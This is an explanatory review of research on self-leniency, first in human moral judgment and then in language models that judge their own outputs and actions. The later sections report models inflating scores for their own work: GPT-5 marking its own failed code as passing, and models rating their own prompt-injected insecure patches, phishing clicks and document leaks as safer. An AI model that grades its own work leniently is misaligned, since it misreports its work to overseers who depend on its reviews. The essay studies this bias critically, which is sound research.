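Weiss and Burgmer also looked for leniency toward oneself and found none in three studies with 1,019 participants in total (*Other-serving double standards*, 2021). In the first study, 452 British participants read six short scenarios that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate hypocrisy. In one scenario, somebody who works from home and is behind on the rent considers reporting a few extra hours. Others involved keeping too much change at a shop and speeding to get to an appointment. Depending on the group, the person in the scenarios was the participant, a close friend the participant had named, or a stranger. Participants rated how acceptable each act would be from 1 to 9.

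People rated their own transgressions at 3.94 on average and a stranger's at 3.81, where higher ratings are more lenient. That difference could easily be chance (p = .476). They rated a friend's transgressions at 4.75, so they judged themselves more harshly than they judged friends, a pattern called hypercrisy.

Weiss and Burgmer found the same hypercrisy when the friend or partner was also the victim. In the second study, 307 German students judged small betrayals between friends, such as inventing a headache to get out of a meeting. They rated these at 4.58 when the friend was the culprit and 3.17 when they themselves were. (The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.54, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 1.3, so the printed figure is probably a mistake.) In the third study, 260 Americans in relationships rated their partner's wrongs at 3.34 and their own at 2.73 on a 7-point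 scale.

In the second and third studies, changing the culprit also changes the victim. If my friend invents a headache, I am the one who loses an evening, and I may feel free to forgive my own loss. That freedom can't be the whole explanation, because the victims in the first study were outsiders and friends were still judged more gently.

Hypercrisy also depended on how people saw the relationship. Those who saw it as a contest, where one person's gain is the other's loss, were more lenient toward themselves. For romantic partners, hypercrisy was not statistically significant among people who held this belief more strongly than most.

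Affection for a friend evidently adds more leniency than having done the act oneself, though the latter may still add a little. If it were the main source of leniency, people should judge their own acts most gently. Weiss and Burgmer also cite experiments in which double standards disappeared when people felt guilty, and others in which envy reversed them.

### Reputation, moral identity and power

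Some people may have a stronger double standard than others. *Being good to look good* (Dong, Kupfer and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people who describe themselves as very moral partly want to appear so. It is easier to look moral by condemning others than by holding oneself to the same standard, so the double standard should be largest in people who claim a strong moral character and care about their reputation.

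The first analysis used survey data from 34,323 people in 25 countries. Respondents had said how wrong they considered acts such as making a false insurance claim, and how often they had done such things in the last five years. The link between moral values and harsher condemnation was slightly stronger among people who cared a lot about status and admiration (slope of 0.10) than among people who cared less (0.07).

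The survey data can't show a double standard directly, because no respondents rated their own acts. Respondents with strong moral values reported fewer transgressions, especially if they cared about reputation. Dong and colleagues suspect that these people hid some of their transgressions from the interviewer. But someone who consistently applies their values, condemning insurance fraud and not committing it, would give the same answers.

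The experiments in the same paper, which had 700 participants in total, are better evidence because they include ratings of the same transgressions committed by oneself and by others. There too, people who claimed a strong moral character judged others more harshly than themselves, mainly when they also cared about their reputation.

In *Seemingly Moral, But Isn't*, Pu, Liu and Jiao (2026) asked 885 people on a Chinese survey platform to rate how acceptable three transgressions were when committed either by themselves or by others. People rated their own transgressions as more acceptable than other people's, regardless of the strength of their moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. The gap was larger among those with a strong moral identity, who also had stricter standards overall.

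To test whether moral identity causes the gap, Pu and colleagues had another 660 people copy out nine moral or nine neutral words and use some of them in a short story about themselves. The gap was larger among people given the moral words. But the intervention is mild and similar to recalling the Ten Commandments, whose effect on cheating did not replicate, so this result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it much.

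In the last experiment, 344 people with a strong moral identity decided how much of 15 yuan to take for themselves or for someone else, with the rest going to charity. They took more when the money was for themselves, except when the researchers had first encouraged them to think about improving themselves. However, nobody in this experiment judged an act, and wanting money more for oneself than for a stranger is a preference about money.

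Pu and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and colleagues of 2,180 people in the United States and China during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most people demanded stricter quarantine from others than from themselves. When they felt seriously threatened, they demanded more of themselves and the difference disappeared. Self-interest may explain this better than a change in their moral views, since quarantine also protects the person who quarantines.

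The best-known claim about who has double standards is that powerful people do. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) reported five experiments in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*. In the first, powerful people condemned other people's cheating more than powerless people did, but cheated more themselves. In the next three, powerful people judged other people's transgressions more strictly than their own. In the last, people whose power was illegitimate judged their own transgressions more strictly than other people's.

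Diederik Stapel, the second author, committed research fraud, which committees at three Dutch universities documented in *Flawed science* (Levelt, Drenth and Noort, 2012). His fraud elsewhere is reason enough not to base any conclusion on this paper until researchers unconnected with him have repeated the experiments, though it doesn't prove that the paper's data are false. The same caution applies to the experiments by Lammers and Stapel that Jones describes, in which people were lenient toward themselves only when they thought about a transgression in abstract terms.

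Such experiments may be difficult to repeat because making people feel powerful is hard. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern*, the usual techniques failed to change how powerful participants felt.

### Intentions and moral superiority

Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley found that the gap between how people see themselves and how they see others is larger for bad acts than for good ones, partly because people judge themselves by their intentions. A good intention can make a bad act seem better, but it adds little to an act that is already good. For example, if I forget a friend's birthday, I can point out that I meant to call.

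Judging an act by its intentions can be fair. It becomes leniency when people credit themselves with good intentions that they didn't have, or that they would refuse to believe a stranger had.

*Examining the asymmetry in judgments of racism in self and others* (Bell, Burkley and Bock, 2018) compared how people judge themselves and others for the same acts. The researchers gave each participant a list of racist behaviours that a fellow student had supposedly committed, but they had based the list on the participant's own behaviour. Across three experiments, people consistently rated themselves as less racist than this other student.

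Because the two sets of behaviours were identical, worse conduct by the fellow student can't explain the difference. But participants were rating a person, and they knew far more about themselves than what was on the list. They could remember their own motives and the times they had behaved well, while what they knew about the fellow student was mainly the racist acts. A fair judge with the same information might also think worse of the fellow student.

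Most people believe that they are more moral than the average person. This belief would be partly accurate if the people who feel most superior also behaved best. Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay tested this in two studies, with 827 and 825 participants, and found that feelings of moral superiority were unrelated to behaviour in two economic games. In the trust game, a player decides how much money to hand to a partner, who may keep it all. In the dictator game, one player alone decides how to split a sum. Games with small stakes cover only a narrow part of moral life.

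Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange made some participants feel morally superior before having them divide the jobs. Those participants were less likely to take the short job openly, particularly if being moral mattered a great deal to them, but they were no less likely to cheat once they had chosen to use the coin.

### How large the effect is

The studies use different scales, so it helps to express L as a share of each scale's full range. Positive values mean leniency toward oneself.

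| Experiment | Act | Own act | Other person's act | L as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valdesolo and DeSteno, 2007 (stranger) | real | about 4 | about 3 | 17% |
| Valdesolo and DeSteno, 2008 (stranger) | real | 4.5 | 3.1 | 23% |
| Dong and Bocian, car accident (stranger) | imagined | −32.6 | −36.0 | 3% |
| Weiss and Burgmer, first study (stranger) | imagined | 3.94 | 3.81 | 2% |
| Weiss and Burgmer, first study (friend) | imagined | 3.94 | 4.75 | −10% |

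The two large values come from the same pair of researchers and fairly small samples, and the replication with 610 people found no such gap. In Weiss and Burgmer's comparison with strangers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5 points, which rules out leniency of more than about 6% of the scale for those scenarios.

Whether the acts were real or imagined doesn't explain the pattern well. Participants in the replication made real choices and were not lenient, while participants in the study by Pu and colleagues were lenient about transgressions they only imagined committing. Sample size doesn't explain it either, because both studies were large. The participants came from different countries and judged different acts, and either difference could matter.

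On this evidence, people probably judge themselves a little more gently than they judge strangers on average, by perhaps a few percent of the scale. That estimate is uncertain, and it is much smaller than the early experiments suggested. The difference also depends heavily on who the other person is. The same person may be easiest on her best friend, then on herself, then on a stranger, and hardest on a political opponent.

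## Why language models give their own work higher scores

On average, people probably judge themselves only slightly more gently than they judge strangers. Language models often prefer their own work by a much larger margin, at least in raw scores. But those scores mostly compare different outputs, so the margin may reflect something other than leniency.

Researchers have offered four main explanations. The model's work may be better. The model may be unsure which output is better and partly guess. It may reward familiar text, and its own text is familiar to it. Or it may recognise the text as its own and favour it for that reason, which is the only explanation of the four in which the score depends on who wrote the text.

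### The first measurements

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and looked for it in chatbots. They compared how often six models won against each other when people judged and when models judged. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when it was the judge. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

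The judges also favoured some models other than themselves, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the judges were biased toward their own answers. They added that a controlled study would be difficult because it's hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. They showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote either, and asked it to choose the better one. When the two summaries swapped places, Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time and GPT-4 25% of the time, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

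One study found self-preference without using human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. If GPT-3.5 agreed with those judgments, it would prefer its own summaries 30% of the time, and the two figures would add up to 100%. In the study, they added up to more than 100% for every pair of models, so the two judges disagreed, each favoring its own work. But the result would be the same if the two models had different standards for a good summary and each wrote to its own.

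### Half a point left over

Outside judges can remove some of this ambiguity. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 7.5 out of 10 and its rivals' answers 6.0, while outside judges give the same two sets 7.0 and 6.0. The outside judges' 1.0-point gap probably reflects a difference in quality. The remaining 0.5 points of the judge's 1.5-point gap are an estimate of L, the amount by which authorship changes the rating.

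The half-point gap is only an estimate of the judge's bias toward itself, because the outsiders' 7.0 stands in for the score the judge would give the same answers under another name. The judge may favor a certain style, whoever uses it. It may have information that the outsiders lack, which makes its higher score correct. Or it may spread its scores more widely than they do. If it gives 7.5 to every answer that outsiders rate at 7.0, including its rivals' best answers, it has no bias toward itself.

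The half-point can also be an underestimate. Many models learn from similar text, so the outsiders may share some of the judge's tastes. Part of the 1.0 attributed to quality would then come from a shared preference for a certain kind of writing.

### When the model's work really is better

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers so that they could measure quality directly. This let them separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge prefers its own answer and is right, from harmful self-preference, where it prefers its own answer although the other is better.

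Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that relates the two. Let w be the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to win. Let v be how often the judge votes for itself when it deserves to win, and u how often it votes for itself when it deserves to lose. The judge's bias B is the share of votes it gives itself minus the share it deserves:

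B = (1 − w)·u − w·(1 − v)

A strong model that deserves to win 80% of its comparisons might vote for itself in 95% of those and in half of the rest. It then votes for itself 86% of the time, which looks like extreme self-preference but is only 6 points more than it deserves (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06). This figure understates the problem, because the model casts 10 points of undeserved votes for itself, and 4 of them are cancelled by comparisons it deserves to win but in which it fails to vote for itself.

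*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but that much of this preference reflects better answers. Chen and colleagues also found that harmful self-preference persists, particularly on questions that the judge itself gets wrong.

When Roytburg and colleagues repeated these experiments, a small version of the model Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) had 173 losing answers on the multiple-choice test MMLU and gave them 54% of its votes on average. The largest version (72 billion) had only 50 losing answers but gave them 62%. The larger model therefore cast far fewer undeserved votes in total (about 31 against 93), but it was more likely to back any particular mistake. Whether stronger models are "more biased" depends on whether one measures the total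 number of undeserved votes or the rate per mistake.

### When the judge is unsure

Someone may vote for their own wrong answer out of poor judgment rather than leniency. A student who can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a wrong solution from a right one, whoever wrote it. Earlier studies had not separated poor judgment from a preference for one's own answers.

To separate them, Roytburg and colleagues took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a rival's. For each question, they found a third model's answer that had also lost to the rival's, and had the judge compare those two answers. Authorship might explain only the difference between the judge's support for its own losing answer and its support for the third model's.

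On the mathematics test MATH-500, for example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 voted for its own losing answers 54.1% of the time and for other models' losing answers about 34% of the time. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves about 20 points, based on only 20 questions.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the method to four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. They report that 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. Each finding in that count is one test, usually of one judge on one dataset. By the printed p-values, 28 of the 54 tests in the main results stayed significant.

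The second figure, 89.6%, concerns the size of the effect and appears to be the share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. The introduction defines it this way, the conclusion puts the part that exceeds the baseline at 10.4%, and the detailed results support this reading. Chae and colleagues also read it this way when they credit the study with explaining almost 90% of the effect. However, a sentence in the abstract attaches the figure to the results that stayed significant, which would suggest that nearly all the self-preference remained.

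The 89.6% appears to be an unweighted average of the percentage drops in 50 of the tests, excluding the four on news summaries. In such an average, a test with 20 questions counts as much as one with more than 2,000, and a test in which the preference reversed counts as a drop of over 100%. The figure doesn't mean that nine out of ten of the models' votes for themselves are guesses.

In simpler terms, judges in the same 50 tests supported their own losing answers, on average, about 5 percentage points more than other models' losing answers. The gap varied widely. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own losing answers by 23 points, while Llama-3.2-3B disfavoured its own by 13.

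"Uncertainty" is also too narrow a word, because the comparison removes the effect of anything that would lead the judge to support a losing answer regardless of its author, including a mistaken belief. A judge that has wrongly concluded that the answer is B will tend to vote for B, whoever gave it. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only third-model answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and the results were consistent with their main ones.

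In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' losing summaries. Without better matching, this is weak evidence that the models are harder on themselves, because the method only ensures that both summaries lost, and one may have lost badly and the other narrowly.

The researchers also used GPT-5 to determine which summaries had lost. OpenAI developed both GPT-5 and the two judges. If GPT-5 is biased toward OpenAI's style, an OpenAI summary that lost anyway may have been unusually poor.

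### Failed tests marked as passed

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found a much larger bias in one setting. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about a single answer, such as whether a piece of code would pass a particular test, rather than comparing whole answers. The researchers knew the right verdict because they could run the code.

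One measure of self-preference is the rate at which a judge passes its own failed work, divided by the average rate at which it passes failed work from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these (38%) as passed. Its average rate for unrelated models' code was 1.9%, so its ratio was about 20. Most other judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2.

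GPT-5 was also the best model in the group at programming, so its mistakes may have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own work as the other model's, depending on which model it was compared with.

These comparisons make general difficulty an unlikely explanation, but a shared blind spot remains possible. A programmer who forgets that a list might be empty will write code that crashes on an empty list, and may miss the bug when she reviews it. Another programmer's code can fail the same test for a reason she notices at once. But if a stranger also forgot about empty lists, she would be just as likely to miss the mistake. GPT-5 was also much too generous to code by a related OpenAI model, which fits either a shared blind spot or a shared taste.

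### When the text is familiar

A judge may also favour its own text because the wording is predictable. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives the successive words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a model assigned every word in a text a probability of one half, the text would have a perplexity of 2. If each probability were one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. (Models work with pieces of words.) Since a model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, its own text usually has low perplexity for it. A judge that rewards low perplexity will therefore favour its own work even if it does not recognise it, and will favour equally predictable text from another source just as much.

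Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed this explanation in 2024. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three researchers found significant self-preference in GPT-4, and that model judges rated low-perplexity (more predictable) answers more highly than human evaluators did. Clear writing is often predictable, so if people had rated those answers just as highly, the judges might only have been rewarding clarity.

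Ansari and colleagues also describe a medical study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which model judges favoured AI-written answers over human ones. The preference seemed to depend more on length and language than on whether the judge could tell who wrote the answer. In one experiment, long answers received high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

If familiarity explains self-preference, it should disappear when a judge's own text and other text are equally familiar. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine models whose internal probabilities they could read. For each judge, they sorted all outputs into four groups by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each group. Only the group with the lowest perplexity gives reliable results, because few of a judge's own outputs fell into the others.

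| Benchmark | Ratio in the most familiar quarter | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |

Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since self-preference remained in programming and, barely, in medical advice. But the IFEval result fits that explanation rather well. The nine judges' ratios on IFEval average about 1.1 before the sorting, and the excess over 1 disappears among familiar texts.

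Familiarity could still explain the programming result, though less easily. A quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own code may be the most familiar in it. Comparing pairs of individual outputs with nearly equal perplexity would be a better test.

### When the judge recognises itself

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. When GPT-4 was shown two summaries side by side, it picked out its own with 73.5% accuracy. When it was shown one summary at a time and asked whether it had written it, it almost always answered no, even when the summary was its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes to every summary. So a judge's ability to recognise its own work can depend on having another text to compare it with.

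The researchers then changed the models' ability to recognize their own writing by fine-tuning them (training an existing model further on chosen examples). GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples that required them to identify which of two summaries was theirs. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference increased linearly with self-recognition. Training on one news dataset also changed the results on the other.

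Judges did not generally prefer the trained models' summaries to the original models' (the average preference was 46%, where 50% is neutral). This suggests that training had not simply improved the summaries, which would have made them easier to recognise and deserving of higher scores. The researchers also trained models on unrelated properties of the summaries, such as their length or number of vowels. These models showed the same linear relationship between recognising their own summaries and preferring them.

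Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. Their training method may also explain the preference. It rewarded the models hundreds of times for choosing their own summary from a pair, so when the models were later asked which summary was better, they may have kept choosing their own out of habit. Training on vowel counts can't rule this out, because it doesn't teach that habit.

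Pombal and colleagues avoided the problem by not training the judges. They asked each of the nine judges whether it had written each output, then divided each judge's own outputs into those it identified as its own and those it didn't.

| Benchmark | Ratio for claimed outputs | Ratio for unclaimed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |

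In programming, judges' scores for their own code depended heavily on whether they identified it as their own. They were too generous when they did, and stricter than with other models' code when they didn't. On HealthBench, judges treated the answers they identified as their own no differently, and on IFEval recognition made little difference.

These results are stronger evidence than the fine-tuning experiment that recognition causes leniency, but the causation could also run in the other direction. A judge that mistakes code for a good solution may be more likely to identify it as its own. One could test this with other models' code that a judge wrongly identifies as its own. If identifying code as its own makes the judge lenient, it should score that code as generously as code it did write, even when the style is unfamiliar.

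### Selections instead of texts

To remove wording as a factor, Chae and colleagues had ten models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. They gave each model the same 200 one-sentence ingredients, which described events, characters, settings and styles, and asked it to choose the 20 most useful for a story. Each model did this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

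Because every selection consisted of sentences from the same pool, no judge could recognise its own phrasing. The selections still differed enough by author that a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. This doesn't establish that the judges could do the same.

In the raw scores, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher than others'. The difference was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5. But Grok 4.3 rated its own selections 0.67 points lower, and the smaller of two Qwen models rated its own 0.90 points lower. Most judges gave Kimi's selections high scores, so a difference in quality probably explains much of Kimi's apparent bias.

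Chae and colleagues estimated self-preference at 0.181 points, using a statistical model to account for each judge's strictness and the general quality of each model's selections. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every quality. Excluding these two judges reduced the estimate to 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

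A judge that gives nearly every selection the same score can appear to favor its own. Suppose a judge gives everything 5.5, and other judges rate its own selections a point below average. The statistical model predicts that the judge will give its own selections 4.5, so the extra point appears as self-preference, even though the judge would have given anyone's selections 5.5.

Individual judges can be biased even when the average bias is near zero. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the size of the bias vary between them, they found no significant self-preference overall but large differences between judges, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point. Some judges may favour their own selections while others do the opposite.

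The experiment suggests that a model doesn't score something higher just because it made it. A cue may be necessary, such as familiar wording or a sign of who the author is. The selections offered little of either, so the result fits both familiarity and recognition as explanations. In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge that a selection was its own, and scores rose.

### Eight judges of medical answers

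Ansari and colleagues tested more recent models on ordinary written answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked about patient care. The models then scored every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked the eight answers to each question, without being told which model had written each one.

The main measure compares where a judge ranks its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give it. By this measure, every judge ranked its own answer too high, on average by 1.22 places. The table also shows how much higher each judge scored its own answer than the other judges scored it. The average ranks follow from the reported win rates.

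| Judge | Own answer's place, by itself | Own answer's place, by others | Places gained | Score difference (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
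| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The two measures differ most for GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but still ranked them above nearly all the others. Terra was probably a strict judge in general. For example, if the other judges give Terra's answer 4.5, and Terra gives it 3.75 but gives every other answer 3.5, Terra still ranks its own answer first despite the lower score. A negative score difference alone therefore doesn't show that a judge is harder on itself than on others.

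Ranks avoid the problem that some judges are stricter than others, but they cap how far a judge can raise its own answers. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its own answers by 2.94 places, but Opus was so close to its cap that we can't use these figures to determine which judge is more biased.

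Averaging the score differences over all eight judges gives a fairer estimate, because each judge's general strictness cancels out. The average is 0.17 points, or about 3% of the scale. The average shift in rank is about 17% of the seven places an answer could move. When answers are close in quality, a small difference in score can move an answer many places, so the same bias can look much larger in the ranking than in the scores.

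The researchers also labelled every answer to 200 of the questions with the name of the model that wrote it. The average shift fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If judges favoured their own answers mainly because they recognised them, the labels should have strengthened the effect. Some judges may have already recognised their answers, or not connected the name with themselves, but shared taste or familiarity explains the result more easily.

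In simulated consultations with patients, the judges ranked their own work 0.53 to 0.62 places too high on average, depending on the length of the conversation. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored their own work lower than the other judges did, by about half a point in the shortest conversations and by 0.14 and 0.10 points, respectively, in the longest.

All of these comparisons use the other models' verdicts as the standard, because the physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol may be overrating its own answers by almost three places, or it may be detecting clinical merits that the other seven judges miss.

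## What changes when a model judges an action as its own

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers almost three places higher than the other judges did, but its answers also differed from the others in content and style. Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. They tested for self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

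### One patch in three places

Suppose a model has to fix a bug. In the same-turn condition, it writes a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rates the correctness of "your patch" in the same reply. In the previous-turn condition, the patch is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user asks the model to rate "the above patch". In the baseline condition, the user starts a new conversation by presenting the patch only as a proposed solution. All three conditions use the same scoring guide, in which a 1 or 2 means the code is fundamentally wrong and a 9 or 10 means it should pass all the tests.

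In the previous-turn condition, only the patch's position suggests that the model wrote it. The researchers call this implicit attribution. They also tried explicit attribution, telling the model in the prompt of a fresh conversation who wrote the patch.

The researchers separately varied who had actually written the patch, for example by pasting GPT-5's patch into an assistant turn in a conversation with Claude.

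### Code, clicks and leaked documents

For code correctness, the models tried to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from open-source software projects. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. Each project's own tests showed whether a patch worked, which gave an outside measure of the score it deserved.

To test security judgments, the researchers planted comments in the same projects. The comments looked like a maintainer's notes and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query that attackers can exploit. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instruction, then asked it to rate a patch's security risk from 0 to 10 or decide whether to approve it.

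The computer-use setting had 200 written scenarios, half about phishing or scam emails and the rest about topics such as fake technical support and genuine system notifications. The document leaks came from Lynch and colleagues' simulated company email scenario, in which the assistant is threatened with replacement.

The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ranged from small ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. The paper gives their number as ten but lists eleven. All were released in 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

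### How far the ratings moved

Every model showed self-attribution bias in at least some settings. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction when the patch appeared as its own work. We can't infer from this ratio how often models approved such patches, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold.

The most extreme shifts occurred when models rated the risk of what they had done. Claude Opus 4's risk rating for its document leaks, for example, sometimes fell from 9 or 10 to 0. Equally extreme shifts upward were 5 to 10 times rarer. Random errors might go in both directions equally often, so the imbalance suggests bias. But if most of these actions scored high in the fresh conversation, as dangerous actions should, few ratings had room to rise that far.

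*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier version of the study, tested models in 65 high-risk computer-use scenarios, such as clicking a phishing link. On average, models first rated the risk at 82 out of 100, then at 61 in a follow-up question after the researchers had made them take the action. The average fell by 20.4 points in this setup and by 15.6 points when the action and the rating were in the same turn.

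The results only partly support the conclusion in both versions that the bias is strongest when the action and the rating share a turn. Sharing a turn harmed ratings of code correctness more, but the follow-up question produced the larger drop in computer use and the larger rise in approvals of insecure code. A developer can't safely assume that either format is better.

When models rated their own answers to factual questions in the earlier version, 50.0% of ratings stayed the same, 34.1% went up and 15.9% went down. The average rise was 0.97 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

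The researchers also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions that had no correct answer. Models became highly confident in whichever answer they had given. Since every option was wrong, the extra confidence can't have come from knowing the subject.

### Wrong code gains more than right code

Self-attribution bias raises a model's ratings of its own wrong code more than those of its correct code. This makes the bias harder to correct than a uniform increase, which a developer could subtract from every rating.

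Khullar and colleagues measured the damage using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests higher than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1 and a judge that guesses gets 0.5. Adding a point to every rating wouldn't affect the AUROC, because the order of the patches would stay the same.

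| Where the model rates its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | about 1 in 100 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | about 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | about 11 in 100 |

Part of the drop may be a ceiling effect. A correct patch that already scores 9 can gain only one point, while a wrong patch that scores 3 can gain seven. Whatever the cause, the ratings are less useful for deciding which patches to merge.

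The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. One passage names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge throughout, but according to the caption of the ratings plot, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code. The caption must be right about the self-ratings, because the paper calls them on-policy, and Claude's ratings of GPT-5's code can't be on-policy. So the 0.89 and 0.92 describe GPT-5, and presumably so does the 0.99 in the table.

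Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 0.99 when GPT-5's patches appeared in Claude's own assistant turns. The paper contrasts this with GPT-5's lower figures to show that testing a judge on code it didn't write can make it look too reliable. But this comparison changes both the judge and whether the judge wrote the code, so Claude might simply be less prone to the bias. Comparing GPT-5's three figures with each other is fairer, because the judge and the code are the same in all three.

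### The judge usually has to be the real author

If the layout alone made the ratings more lenient, GPT-5 should rate a Claude patch pasted into GPT-5's turn as leniently as its own.

Suppose GPT-5 rates its own wrong patch 4 in a fresh conversation and 6 in its own turn, and rates Claude's equally wrong patch 4 and 4.2 in the same two layouts. The layout would explain only about 0.2 of the two-point rise, and the remaining 1.8 would depend on GPT-5 having written the patch.

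Khullar and colleagues made this comparison for many pairs of models and found a similar pattern. The gap between the two positions was largest when the judge was the real author and was often small or absent otherwise. This held for code correctness, code security and short stories about moral dilemmas.

The result also makes a shared blind spot a less likely explanation, since a judge that can't see a mistake should miss it wherever the code appears. GPT-5 told its good patches from its bad ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, but did so less well when the patch appeared as its own.

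According to a passage in the paper's appendix, the judge in the comparisons between models was told that a different model wrote the text. If so, the leniency may have disappeared because of that statement and not because the judge failed to recognise the text as its own. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the main text describes the method as pasting and such statements had little effect elsewhere in the paper.

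Computer use is an exception. The judges' ratings fell substantially even though none of them had chosen the actions in those scenarios. A possible reason is that a click has almost no style. A model may be able to tell that a long patch isn't in its own style, but nothing about a click contradicts the suggestion that the model made it. One could test this guess by pasting in code of different lengths to see whether leniency toward other authors' work fades as the code gets longer.

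The evidence from essays by other authors is unclear. In the paper's table, seven of the ten models shift in the direction labelled self-critical, by as much as 2.42 points for Google's Gemma 3. According to the text, however, models rated essays as less harmful when the essays were presented as their own. The label is probably reversed, since a negative change in a harmfulness rating means a more lenient judgment.

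### More thinking, same leniency

The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security risk of its own code, to test whether models give lenient ratings because they answer too quickly. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning. Khullar and colleagues suggest this happens because the interaction becomes less on-policy. A reasoning model works through a problem before it writes the patch, but the follow-up conversation contains only the patch. The more the model reasoned, the smaller the share of its own work that is included when it gives the rating.

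A structural bias should persist when the judge tries to be accurate, and this result is consistent with that. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and one task, and because a model can use extra reasoning for something other than checking itself. A stronger test would be to ask the model directly to look for reasons its patch might be unsafe.

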